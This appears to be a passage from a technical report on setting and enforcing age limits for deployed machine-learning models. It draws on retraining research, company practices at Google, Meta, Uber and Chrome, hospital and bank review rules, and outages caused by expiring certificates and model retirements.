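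*Performance forecasting.* Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, criticise CARA for assuming that the task stays equally difficult and that the data hardly change. Their own method forecasts the error of each model, including models that don't exist yet, in each future period. It fits a simple regression to the past errors of earlier models, and one of its inputs is the time between training and use, which is the model's age. The aim is to minimise

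α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods),

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. With α = 0.9, retraining costs as much as being wrong on 90% of one period's cases.

Because forecasts from so little data are unreliable, the method compares the 95th percentile of total cost, rather than the average, for retraining and for keeping the model, and picks the option with the lower figure. Over a range of values of α, it had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on the seventh. On the electricity data with α = 0.9, it came within 0.01 of the best possible cost of 2.68. With α = 0.1 it retrained too rarely, 2.5 times on average when the ideal was 5.6. The payment company Cash App, whose risk team worked on the method, says in its summary, *When to Retrain a Machine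 Learning Model*, that a user has to provide a rough value for α and some records of past performance.

*Risk and ambiguity.* In *Some models are useful, but when?* (2025, first released in 2024), Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues consider whether to retain a model, recalibrate its results with a small new sample, or refit it. They focus on statistics calculated from a model's predictions, such as how strongly electricity demand responds to price. They score each option by its expected squared error and subtract one penalty for *risk*, the ordinary variation between samples, and another for *ambiguity*, the uncertainty about how far the model has decayed since anyone last measured it. The user chooses how heavily to weigh each penalty.

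The ambiguity penalty is useful for age limits because an operator usually knows less about a model's performance the longer the model goes unchecked. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest a way to choose the penalties. Retaining the model is almost certainly right just after training, so they set the penalties high enough that the method would recommend anything else at that point less than, say, 5% of the time. An operator could choose an age limit similarly, by deciding how many false halts a year are acceptable and setting the limit to stay within that number.

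The method was applied to Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from internet searches. With the data available in 2008, keeping the model was the better choice under most settings of the penalties. By 2009 the settings were evenly split, and by 2011 refitting was better under nearly all of them. In the 2012–13 season, the service estimated about twice the true number of cases.

### Whether any of these methods can halt

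None of the three includes halting as an option. CARA can only keep the model or retrain it. Regol and colleagues train an initial model so that one is always available. Hoffman and colleagues mention that someone with a bad model could collect real data and ignore the predictions, but don't make this one of their options.

Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which Google Flu Trends didn't consistently beat a simple projection from official flu figures that were two weeks old. If that's right, halting the model and using the projection was a workable option, but a framework that compared only retaining, recalibrating and refitting the model would have left it out.

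The same gap appears in two more recent studies. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) allows four actions: continue, retrain, alert a person or restore the previous model. Some model keeps running in every case. An alert costs 5% as much as a retraining, and a rollback costs 20% as much. On 13 data streams, policies that simply retrained often did best when the cost of retraining was low. The four-action policy beat three simpler policies at once on only four streams, and only within a limited range of costs. Assigning a cost to alerts is still a good idea when setting a soft limit, because treating them as free would justify an alert every day.

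*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) accounts for the time it takes to train and deploy a replacement, during which the old model keeps serving. In simulations where models didn't learn between retrainings, retraining on a schedule beat both error alarms and drift detection when the change was sudden or gradual. Random noise often triggered the error alarms, which used up a limited retraining budget before any real change occurred. Age limits also have to allow for the delay. If an emergency retraining takes two days, the courier firm has to start it by about day 3.6 to have a new model by the 5.6-day break-even.

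These methods leave out halting because they assume that the operator can get a new model by paying for it, perhaps after a delay. If that is true, an old model rarely has time to become worse than a decent fallback. An age limit is for the case where the operator has already decided to retrain but the new model doesn't arrive. Operators face the choice between an old model and a fallback in practice. One engineer interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* said his team switches to a simpler model if the main one's performance drops, and stays on it until someone repairs the main one.

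Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, do model halting. Their controller works as follows:

1. It picks a random sample of recent cases and obtains the correct answers.
2. It calculates the model's error rate on the sample and adds a margin for sampling error, which gives an upper bound on the true rate.
3. If the bound is below a set threshold, the model keeps running. If it is above, the system declines to answer or hands over to a fallback, and the controller considers retraining or a rollback.

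If the threshold is the fallback's error rate, the controller's rule is close to the break-even rule, with measured error in place of age. The margin added to the measured error makes the controller cautious. Suppose the old model is wrong on 10% of cases and the fallback on 15%. With 100 labelled cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 12 points for a single check at 95% confidence. The bound is then 22%, so the controller halts a model that is better than its replacement. Reducing the margin to 5 points, the difference between the two error rates, would take about 600 labelled cases, and more if the margin has to hold at every check, as the controller's does.

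Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no periods of unsafe operation on three data streams, at moderate cost. However, the controller needs recent answers. If those take months to arrive, or the system that collects them has failed, an operator could use an age limit as the backup trigger for the same handover.

Operators can also set an age limit using only the probability of a sudden change. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining when the probability that the world has changed exceeds the cost of an unnecessary update divided by the cost of using an outdated model. Halting needs a slightly different rule, because a halt is only a mistake if the model is still good. If each day of running the old model gains G over the fallback when the model is still good and loses R relative to the fallback when a change has ruined it, halting is better when the probability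 of ruin exceeds G / (G + R).

With a gain of £100 and a loss of £900, the threshold is 10%. If there is a 2% chance each month of a ruinous change that nobody notices, the probability that one has happened passes 10% after about five months, so that is the age limit even if the model shows no gradual decay. But even three years of data with no such change can't rule out the 8% a month mentioned earlier, and at that rate the limit would be just over one month. An operator who can't narrow the range should probably set an alert at one month and have someone check the model, because a fixed halt between one month and five would be hard to justify.

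### Version limits in reinforcement-learning training

Systems that train large language models already apply similar hard limits, counted in versions instead of days. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates answers, a program scores them, and a trainer uses the scores to adjust the model. Generating and training at the same time is faster, but the model then learns from answers that an older version wrote. *STALEFLOW* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that cap this lag by holding back new answers when too many are waiting. In its experiments, caps of one and three versions gave learning comparable to training with no lag, while a cap of ten or no cap made training collapse. The paper's own system processed up to 2.68 times as much text per second as one with no lag. The best cap varies between systems. *RLAX* (2025) reports that raising one limit from 16 versions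 to 32 cut the time per training step from 75 to 45 seconds, and recommends trial runs because the effect on learning depends on the task. In *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), which covers a related training method, adding a cap of six raised average accuracy by 0.10, 1.13 and 0.67 percentage points on three sizes of model. As with deployed models, lower accuracy in older versions can have a cause other than age. In *DORA* (2026), answers from the current version were correct 58.9% of the time and answers one version old 55.6%, but the gap arose because the problems differed in difficulty. Harder problems take longer to answer, so an update is more likely to arrive before the answer is finished.

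## Comparing the limit with those that operators have published

An operator who has worked out an age limit will find few published limits to compare it with. Google, Meta and Uber have written about keeping models up to date, but most of the rules they describe either alert someone or stop a new model from going live. The only clear automatic hard limit in their public documents is in the source code of Google's Chrome browser. Hospitals and banks use review dates, which don't stop a model by themselves.

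To compare limits, an operator needs to know how each one measures a model's age, what maximum age it sets, who chose that maximum and what happens when a model reaches it.

### Google's early advice

Google's 2017 checklist, by Breck and colleagues, includes two tests that a team can use to set an age threshold. In the first, the team measures how much worse its older models perform. Breck and colleagues suggest a small live experiment with models of several ages, which gives a curve of quality against age. In the second, the team monitors the deployed model's age and uses the curve to decide at what age to raise an alert. The checklist gives no standard threshold because each team has to find its own.

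Some users get worse service while the experiment runs, which is a reason to keep it small. But a small experiment can miss a real difference, as the August trial on Puffer probably did.

A team can earn the checklist's top rating without an age alert. The 28 tests come in four groups of seven, and each automated test earns a point. The final score is the lowest group total, and anything above five earns the top rating. A team that automated everything except the age alert would score six. In a survey of several dozen Google teams, no test was used by more than 80% of them, so at least a fifth had no age monitoring that met the checklist's standard.

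Zinkevich sets monitoring priorities by how much performance drops when a model is a day, a week or a quarter old. If a product loses significant quality after one day without an update, an engineer should watch it continuously. The search model for the Google Play app store could do harm in under a month without an update.

How often models needed updating also varied within a single product. In What's Hot, a feature of the Google Plus social network, models that took the identity of each post as an input needed much more frequent updates than those that didn't. This is probably because what a model learns about individual posts doesn't help it score new ones, whereas what it learns about general attributes still applies.

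Zinkevich adds that these needs can change when a team adds or removes inputs. The team should then measure decay again before relying on its old limit. If the bread model started using an identifier for each promotion, it might become much less accurate as soon as the promotions changed, even if it had previously stayed accurate for weeks.

### Why a retraining schedule isn't an age limit

According to Zinkevich, most systems that serve advertisements have to update every day because new advertisements arrive every day. This retraining schedule sets how often a new model should go live, but not whether the system should halt or keep running on the old model if no new one arrives on day two.

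If the courier firm treated its nightly schedule as a hard limit, it would halt after one missed run. The model's data would then be two days old, and the model would still be worth 100 − 18 × 2 = £64 a day more than the fixed rules. If 5% of runs failed, the firm would halt about 17 times a year if the failures were independent, and five or six times if they tended to persist. Every halt would be false when it began, although the old model could become worse than the rules during a long stall.

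### Meta's delivery times and release checks

Meta's detailed published figures on freshness are delivery times. In 2021, delivery took three to six hours. Meta first cut this to one or two hours for some critical models, partly by letting serving machines copy files from each other and by making the snapshots smaller. In 2022 and 2023 it began to send partial updates every 15 minutes, which cut the delay to between 10 and 30 minutes. In recent years the delay has been one minute.

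These figures describe how fast updates arrive when the system works. They don't show how old a model can get before Meta would consider its age a problem or stop using it. Meta says some models do well with hourly updates while others need them every minute. Its control system tracks whether the serving machines have installed their updates. Any operator with many machines needs a check like this, because one machine can be stuck on an old snapshot while the rest are up to date.

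Model owners at Meta can choose between three ways of checking an update:

- **Thorough checks** take tens of minutes, followed by the 15-minute trial on a tenth of the machines described earlier.
- **Light checks** take a few minutes, and the release happens either all at once or in two steps with a one-minute wait.
- **Basic checks** let updates go out in real time. The owner relies on detecting failures quickly and rolling back.

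More thorough checks raise the lowest age limit that an owner can set. If the checks take 30 minutes, a snapshot is at least 45 minutes old before most machines load it, so a 30-minute age limit could never be met. An owner who needs fresher models has to accept lighter checks and more risk of a bad update.

Meta's 2024 account of how it keeps its advertising models reliable describes Snapshot Validator, a system that automatically tests the quality of each new snapshot on held-out data and determines whether it can go live. Meta says the system reduced snapshot corruption by 74% in two years and protects more than 90% of its advertisement-ranking models. If the system rejects a snapshot, the previous one presumably stays in service, and Meta doesn't describe an age limit for it.

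Meta also says it plans "more aggressive staleness SLAs" (service-level agreements), which are commitments to keep a model from becoming more than a stated amount out of date. The phrase suggests that Meta already had such targets in 2024, but the company published neither the numbers nor the consequences of missing them.

### Three different clocks at Uber

Uber's *Model Excellence Scores*, published in 2024, describes a rule close to an age limit as defined here. Uber scores its models on several indicators, including the freshness of their training data. The team responsible for a model sets the freshness target. If the model misses it, Uber marks the indicator as failing and alerts the team, which can retrain the model on newer data or fill in data that arrived late. Uber reports that automated retraining has lowered the average age of its models, but gives neither the average nor a typical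 target.

Uber also notifies the owners of related models when one model fails an indicator. This is worth copying wherever one model's output is another's input. If the supermarket chain fed its bread forecasts into a second model that schedules bakery shifts, the second model could be a day old and still produce bad schedules because the bread model was out of date.

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, from October 2025, gives a figure of 30 days, counted from a model's last offline evaluation. Uber calculates a safety score for groups of models, and one component is the share of live models evaluated offline within that period. A model with year-old training data counts toward that share if someone tested it yesterday, whatever the result. If a model goes more than 30 days without a test, the score falls but the model keeps running.

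Uber's automatic interventions respond to problems other than a model's age. In high-risk cases, the company can block a model's release until its team fixes the problem. During a gradual release, the system returns to the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use cross their thresholds. Both measures keep an older model in service, which brings it closer to any hard age limit.

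A third rule, which sounds the most like a hard limit, depends on how long a model has gone unused. In Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021), owners can set an "expiration period" for a model, after which the system warns the relevant people and retires the model automatically. A model that makes predictions every day never expires under this rule, however old its data. Uber introduced the rule because engineers forgot to remove old models, which took up memory and slowed the service.

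A rule like this could remove a fallback model, since a simpler model kept for emergencies gets no requests while the main model works and therefore looks abandoned. An operator with automatic retirement should exempt its fallback models or send them some test requests every week.

### Chrome's expiry dates for models on users' devices

Chrome downloads small models and runs them on users' computers and phones. The code of Chromium (2019), the open-source project on which Chrome is built, lists their tasks, including spotting phishing pages, detecting a page's language and predicting how someone will respond to a request to send notifications. Each model can come with a validity period, after which the browser deletes the model unless a separate setting exempts it.

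Another file from Chromium (2021) lists reasons for removing a model, two of which concern expiry. One is that the model has expired, and the other is that the browser found it had already expired when loading it. The second is useful on a laptop that has been switched off for months, because the model may have expired when no program was running to check. The same file has a code for decisions that can't use a model because none is available on the device. A copy of Chromium's code from September 2025 still includes an expiry time for stored models.

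This is a hard limit, but it doesn't use model age as defined here. The period is how long a model stays valid in the device's storage, so it appears to start when the model arrives. A model trained on year-old data could arrive today and get a full period. The server can set a different period for each model it supplies, and the file that defines the setting gives no standard length.

Chrome meets several of the conditions that favour a hard limit. Devices can be out of contact for weeks, and no engineer can examine the model on each one. For many of the listed tasks, losing the model also does little harm. If the browser can't predict whether someone wants a shortcut for sharing pages, it can show its usual toolbar. A hard limit is harder to justify for phishing detection, because an attacker who blocked updates for long enough could get the detector deleted. The exemption lets developers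 keep an old model where having none would be worse. Google may also have set the limit for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as freeing storage space.

The exemption is easy to misread because two comments in the code contradict each other. The name `keep_beyond_valid_duration` implies that turning the setting on keeps the model, and a comment on the validity period confirms this. But the comment on the setting itself reads "Whether to delete the model once valid_duration has passed." A developer who relied on that comment might turn the setting on to enforce the limit, which would disable the limit instead.

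### Review dates in hospitals

Van Calster and colleagues claim that every clinical model has an expiration date, but software can't enforce a date that nobody has written down. Two practices in medicine come closer to setting an explicit date.

The first is to update a model every year. QRISK, which British doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, has had yearly updates. This is a retraining schedule and doesn't stop anyone from using an earlier version. If a surgery's software missed an update, it could keep calculating risks with the old version. Outcomes couldn't show in time whether that version was still accurate, because a full check of a ten-year prediction takes ten years.

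The second is *recurring local validation*. Under this proposal, a hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and again at regular intervals, instead of relying on a test done once at other hospitals. Time is counted from the last local test. Local tests can also reveal problems unrelated to age. EuroSCORE II predicted too few deaths at the Latin American heart centre from the start, which a local test would have shown but an age limit would not.

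Small hospitals may have too few cases for frequent tests to be informative. The heart centre had between 9 and 24 deaths a year. If a model correctly predicts 16 deaths, chance alone can move the actual number up or down by half. A yearly review there could detect four times as many deaths as predicted, but it would probably miss an error of 30%. Pooling several years would give a more precise estimate, but much of the data would be old.

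A hospital that adopts recurring validation also has to decide what happens when a test is late, because a date in a committee's calendar has no effect on the software. The hospital could store the due date with the model and have the software label every prediction after that date as overdue for review. If the test still hadn't happened three months later, the software could hide the percentages and show only the ranking of patients. The label would be a soft limit, and hiding the percentages would be a hard limit on one use of the model.

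### Review dates in banks

The main guidance on models for US banks used to be SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter that called for a review of each model at least once a year. The three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced the same change. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new approach as more principles-based.

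The validation section of the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not set a minimum of one validation a year. How often a bank validates a model depends on the model's purpose, how it works, how often it changes and what data are available. For models that matter little to the business, it may be enough to list them and monitor their performance and whether they are becoming more important. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

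The guidance doesn't require a bank to stop a model when its review lapses. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They will criticize a bank when its insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law (KPMG, 2026). Whether an overdue model keeps running therefore depends on the bank's own policy.

Banks normally validate a model before its first use, but an urgent need may force them to use it earlier. In that case, the Federal Reserve's guidance recommends telling the people affected about the model's limitations and choosing suitable controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank could treat an overdue review the same way. For example, it could let the model approve small loans but send large ones to a person until the review is done.

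A model that is reviewed every year still needs an age limit. A new model at the lender described earlier goes live with data that are 13 months old. If refreshes stop straight away and the next review is a year later, the data will be 25 months old by then, five months past the lender's 20-month limit. Approving the model at that review restarts the review period but doesn't make the data any newer. The lender should record both the review date and the date of the data in its list of models.

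Two other parts of the guidance affect a bank that plans to use an age limit:

- **Fallback rules may escape review.** The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a lender's fallback is a short list of such rules, it may never get the scrutiny that the model gets, even though it would decide every loan after a halt.
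- **Banks may not know the age of models they buy.** Vendors don't always share the data, code or methods behind their products. A bank that wants to limit model age should ask for the date of the newest training data in the contract, because the date of installation can be much later.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), but the agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to cover them. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

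### How many hard limits are public

| Rule | What the clock measures | Limit | Who sets it | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breck and colleagues' checklist | Age of the live model | Taken from the team's own curve | The team | Alert |
| Meta's staleness targets | Not stated | Not published | Not stated | Not stated |
| Uber's data freshness indicator | Age of the training data | Not published | The model's owners | Alert and a failing mark |
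| Uber's safety score | Time since the last offline evaluation | 30 days | Uber | Lower score |
| Uber's automatic retirement | Time since last use | Not published | The model's owners | Warning and removal |
| Chromium's validity period | Time in the device's storage | Varies by model | The server supplying the model | Deletion, unless exempt |
| Recurring local validation | Time since the last local test | Varies | The hospital | Depends on the hospital |
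| Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance | Time since the last validation | No fixed interval | The bank | Depends on the bank |

Meta's Snapshot Validator isn't in the table because it judges new snapshots by quality and has no clock.

Of the public examples here, only Chromium's is an automatic hard limit that can remove a model still in use. None of the examples halts a model based on the age of its newest training data. SOL's expiry times apply to predictions, and the retirement dates that AI vendors announce reflect decisions to withdraw a product.

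Finding one hard limit among only three companies, Google, Meta and Uber, doesn't show that such limits are rare, because a limit can easily go unnoticed. Someone who read only Google's published advice, which recommends an alert, would conclude that Google doesn't halt old models. The hard limit is visible only because Chrome's underlying code is public. Most companies keep their code private, and a threshold may be a single line in a settings file that no engineer would think to write about. A bank that halts its fraud detector after 30 days would also have good reason not to announce it.

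The lack of a published limit is still weak evidence that Meta and Uber don't have one, because both have described their safeguards at length, including release checks and rollbacks, and a hard age limit would have fitted into those accounts. They may not need one. Their models mostly run on the companies' own servers, where engineers can respond to an alert, and Uber says its checks now reveal within hours declines that used to last for days. Chrome's models run on devices that nobody is monitoring. An operator should therefore compare itself with systems that have similar access to engineers and similar delays in learning outcomes, even if they are in another industry. Uber's 30 days is the only current number in the table, but it would be a poor age limit to copy because it measures how recently someone tested a model.

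## Preparing for outages caused by the limit

Operators have published little about hard age limits on models, so evidence of what happens when one takes effect has to come from other systems that stop on a fixed date. Vendors shut down language models on announced dates, and software rejects security certificates once they expire. Neither date is based on a measured decline in performance. Many systems still break when the date arrives, even though someone usually knew it well in advance.

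### Language models that vendors shut down

Many applications use a language model that runs on its vendor's servers. The application sends the vendor some text and the name of a model, and gets an answer. Once the vendor retires that model, requests for it fail, even if it still worked well for the customer. The customer can't keep an old copy running, as they could with ordinary software.

Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, recalculated a census of 22 model retirements at three vendors. The median time from release to retirement was about 16.4 months, with a range from 3.9 to 40.3 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. The same model can also have different end dates on different services. Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own service on 19 February 2026, but Google Cloud gave a later date. A customer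 therefore needs to record where a model runs as well as its name.

Notice periods vary too. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised ones and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google publishes the earliest possible shutdown date for its main models and gives at least two weeks for previews.

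Kim measured how customers respond to this notice by searching GitHub, a code-sharing site, for changes that moved an application off a retired model. The search found 22,555 candidate changes in 17,703 projects between 2024 and 2026. Of these, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 concerned models that vendors had already shut down. Two people checked 300 of the matches by hand and agreed that only 62% were real migrations, so Kim adjusted the estimates for the errors.

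About 82% of migrations came after the shutdown, and the median migration was 39 days late. Of the late migrations that the two people checked, 40% were repairs to a live application, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% were updates to lists of models. If those proportions hold for all late migrations, about a third of all migrations were repairs to applications that had already stopped working. The search would also have missed applications that broke and nobody fixed.

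Longer notice seems to help, though much of the evidence comes from a single case. These are some of Kim's figures, before the adjustment:

| Retired product | Notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
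| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

The last row stands out, but leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have made people plan ahead. Without that row, the simple average is 89% for the six retirements with 60 to 114 days' notice and 77% for the five with about six to eight months, so six months' warning was still too little for most of these customers.

A deadline that moves may not prompt anyone to act. Google postponed the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and from February to July customers left at a nearly constant rate of 23 to 29 changes a week, with no rush at either date. Kim can't tell whether this was because Google's shutdown was gradual or because few of these projects depended on the model. But a team that has already raised its age limit twice can't count on anyone to hurry before the third deadline.

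### Why small repairs came late

Most migrations were small. The median one changed two files, added 14 lines of code and deleted six. Applications that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of six new lines, and those that also looked up documents needed 155. Fine-tuned applications, whose owners had trained the vendor's model further on their own examples, needed 693, because the extra training was lost with the old model.

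So effort can't explain most of the delay. The usual preparations didn't make people migrate much earlier either. A few projects sent their requests through an intermediate layer that makes it easier to switch models, but 70% of their migrations were late. Another 85 projects went through at least two retirements. They migrated late 73% of the time at both the first retirement and the later ones, although they migrated sooner at the later ones. Some owners learned of a retirement only when requests started failing. Kim points out that a vendor's e-mail may go to a contractor who set up the account, and suggests putting the warning in the model's responses, where the running application can detect it.

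In about 8% of the real migrations, the application failed silently, catching the error and returning something that looked like an answer. One dog-breed identification program returned "Golden Retriever" every time. An age limit can cause the same kind of failure. If the bread model reaches its limit and the system switches to last week's sales without alerting anyone, the chain could run on that fallback for months. The fallback should label its output and keep alerting people until the model is back.

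Customers who switch in a hurry also risk getting different decisions. Ku and Siddiqui gave the same 50 approve-or-decline cases to a model and to the replacement recommended by the hosting company Groq. The two models disagreed on 19 cases, and approvals fell from 23 to 6 with the replacement. Some of the gap may come from the models' different settings. Still, anyone replacing a model that makes such decisions should run this kind of comparison first, but only 11% of the changes in Kim's study added any test.

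Some organisations may work too slowly to get much use from a model before its vendor retires it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 mentions of language models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the vendor had already retired the model by the time of publication or was due to retire it within two years. A hospital that spent the first year after a model's release validating it would typically have about four months left to use it.

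### O2's network and Firefox's add-ons

A security certificate is a digital document that lets a program check that a machine or software is genuine. It has an expiry date, after which programs that check the date reject it.

At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired inside software that the mobile operator O2 had bought from Ericsson to manage its customers' connections, causing the software to fail. The outage lasted almost 23 hours, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the UK regulator Ofcom. It affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, who at times couldn't use mobile data, make calls or receive messages. The fault also affected SoftBank's users in Japan, London's transport timetables and some NHS trusts, according to Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018). Daffron and Quantrill (2018) report in *Expired certificates to blame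 in O2 outage* that it affected more than 11 countries.

O2's incident team was at work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours. The company then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network, finishing at 3:12 the next morning. Ericsson said it was decommissioning the faulty software (IT-Online, *Ericsson working to restore O2 services in the UK*, 2018).

Ericsson had hardcoded the certificate into the software, and nobody had told O2 that this was a risk. Ofcom considered O2's acceptance tests robust and found that O2 had not breached its duties. Tests run with the current date would have passed until that morning. Ofcom now expects network companies to ask their suppliers how they manage certificates. Anyone buying a system that contains a model should likewise ask whether the model has an age limit, when the limit will take effect and who can change it.

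Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had an outage even though it knew when one of its certificates would expire. Firefox only runs add-ons (small extra programs such as ad blockers) that Mozilla has signed. Each of the more than 15,000 add-ons has its own certificate, but nearly all depend on one shared *intermediate* certificate. When that expired on 4 May 2019, almost all add-ons stopped working. Mooney estimates in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* that 40 to 50% of Firefox users have add-ons.

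Mozilla had known the intermediate certificate's expiry date for two years and had already generated a replacement. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, trace the failure to assumptions that nobody had compared. The teams that signed add-ons believed that Firefox didn't check the date. Firefox's developers knew that it ignored the dates on individual add-ons' certificates, but may not have realised that it still checked the date on the intermediate certificate. The testers didn't know they needed to test for this. A calendar reminder wouldn't have helped, because the people who knew the date thought the expiry was harmless. An age limit can lead to the same mistake if the team that trains the model thinks the limit only sends an alert, but another team has built it to halt the model.

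Firefox checks each user's add-ons about once a day, at a different time for each user, so the failure spread gradually. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that the company used this delay to send out a change that postponed further checks. Mooney says the change went out about six hours after the expiry. If the daily checks were spread evenly, Firefox would have rechecked add-ons for only about a quarter of its users by then. An operator with many machines can gain similar time to respond by having each one check its model's age at a random time of day.

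The full repair was harder. Mozilla needed a certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, so that existing add-ons would work without changes. An engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla keeps its most important key offline, and a few failed attempts took an hour or two each. The team then put the certificate inside a special add-on. This add-on also needed a signature, but the team had switched off the signing service. They released the add-on less than nine hours after starting work, and it took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users.

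Even then, the fix didn't reach people who had opted out of Mozilla's research studies, because it went out through the channel built for those studies. The last repair went out on 24 May. Some users permanently lost data stored by their add-ons. A halt shouldn't destroy anything that people might need for recovery, so an operator should normally stop using an over-age snapshot without deleting it.

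Mozilla decided to list everything in Firefox that has an expiry date, and to build an update channel that works when everything else is down. A similar list would be just as useful for models, and should include the expiry dates of the fallback and of any passwords and certificates that the retraining pipeline uses.

### Cloudflare's bad file

A refresh can cause an outage too. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file that lists its input features. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines, because bots change tactics quickly.

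On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare filled a file of machine-learning features with duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally lists about 60 features, and the software that routes traffic had reserved memory for up to 200. When the new file listed more than 200, the software crashed instead of rejecting the file, and visitors to Cloudflare's customers' sites got error pages.

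The errors began shortly before 11:30 UTC. At first, only some of the database machines produced bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the team suspected an attack. The team then stopped generating new files, restored an earlier one and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

Keeping the last good file would probably have prevented most of the outage, since restoring one ended it. Each machine would have had to check a new file before switching to it, reject any with too many features, and store a good copy on disk in case the machine restarted. Bot detection would then have run for about three hours on a file from that morning. It might have missed some new bots, but the websites would have stayed up. A size check wouldn't catch every bad file, and would have passed one with 60 wrong features.

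A badly designed age limit could have brought the outage back. If the machines had rejected the bad files but also had a 30-minute hard limit on the old file, they would have reached that limit at about noon, with no good replacement available. If the software had then stopped routing traffic, the limit would only have delayed the outage by half an hour. At the limit, the software should stop scoring and let the traffic through.

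With that fallback, other software also has to be able to tell a missing score from a score of zero. An older version of Cloudflare's software kept routing traffic that day but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules that blocked bots would have blocked large numbers of real visitors.

### Using expired data for a limited time

The internet's naming system has a compromise between discarding expired data at once and using it forever. When someone visits a website, a server called a resolver looks up the site's numerical address and keeps a copy for later visitors. The site's own name servers set how long the copy stays valid. Under the usual reading of the old rules, the resolver had to discard the copy after that. If an attack had knocked out the name servers when the copy expired, visitors couldn't reach the site, even though its address usually hadn't changed.

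Lawrence, Kumari and Sood (2020), in *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency*, the internet standard also known as RFC 8767, allow resolvers to use expired copies when they can't get new ones. Their suggested method works like this:

1. The resolver uses an unexpired copy if it has one. Otherwise it asks the site's name servers.
2. If it has no answer after 1.8 seconds, it replies with the expired copy and keeps trying. The reply is valid for only 30 seconds.
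3. After a failed attempt, it waits at least 30 seconds before asking again.
4. It discards the copy one to three days after it expired.

"Stale" here means past the expiry date, even if the address is still correct. The standard is based on the assumption that "stale bread is better than no bread". Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, has used the method since 2011, and Lawrence and colleagues report that it prevented major incidents. They describe operators' experience but don't compare resolvers with and without the method.

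They also explain the choice of time limit. Less than a day is enough for the vast majority of outages, but a week gives people time to notice the problem and repair it, since the right people can be hard to find.

The bread model's two limits already work roughly this way, with an alert at 7 days and a halt at 21. The resolver may use expired data only if it has recently tried to replace that data. The chain's ordering program could similarly record every attempt to fetch a new snapshot. If the program that fetches snapshots has crashed and made no attempt for two days, someone should be told well before day 7.

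The other detail is that a resolver stops using its old copy if the site's name servers reply that the name no longer exists. It uses expired data only when it gets no proper answer. Age limits should work the same way. A model with no successor can keep running until it reaches its limit, but one that engineers have withdrawn because of a fault should stop at once, regardless of its age.

The grace period is a security risk because someone can keep an old address in use by attacking the site's name servers, much as a fraud ring might keep an old fraud detector in use by blocking its updates. Lawrence and colleagues reply that attackers with that much power could probably do worse.

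### Dropping a check when its data are too old

Chrome's engineers changed what happened at an age limit but kept the limit's length. The limit is part of Chrome's support for Certificate Transparency, a system in which issuers record website certificates in public logs so that anyone can look for fraudulent ones. Chrome checks that a site's certificate comes with proof from logs on a list that Chrome keeps. As the list ages, it is missing more of the new logs, so Chrome could reject good certificates.

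In 2016, each copy of Chrome stopped trusting its list of logs ten weeks after its build date. With no trusted logs, no certificate could pass the check. Chrome required the check for certificates from the company Symantec, so it completely blocked sites that used them. *SSL issues with Chromium* (2016), a notice on the messaging site matrix.org, reported that some copies of the browser could no longer connect, including the default one in the Ubuntu operating system. Chromium reported the same fault in two versions of WebView, Android's component for showing web pages.

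That November, *Defang the CT Timebomb* (Sleevi, 2016) changed the code so that an out-of-date browser skips the check. Engineers call this *failing open*. The earlier behavior, blocking the site, was *failing closed*. The rule is still in force. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* states that the browser stops enforcing the check once its list is 70 days old, and Tong (2026) notes in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* that Firefox has the same limit.

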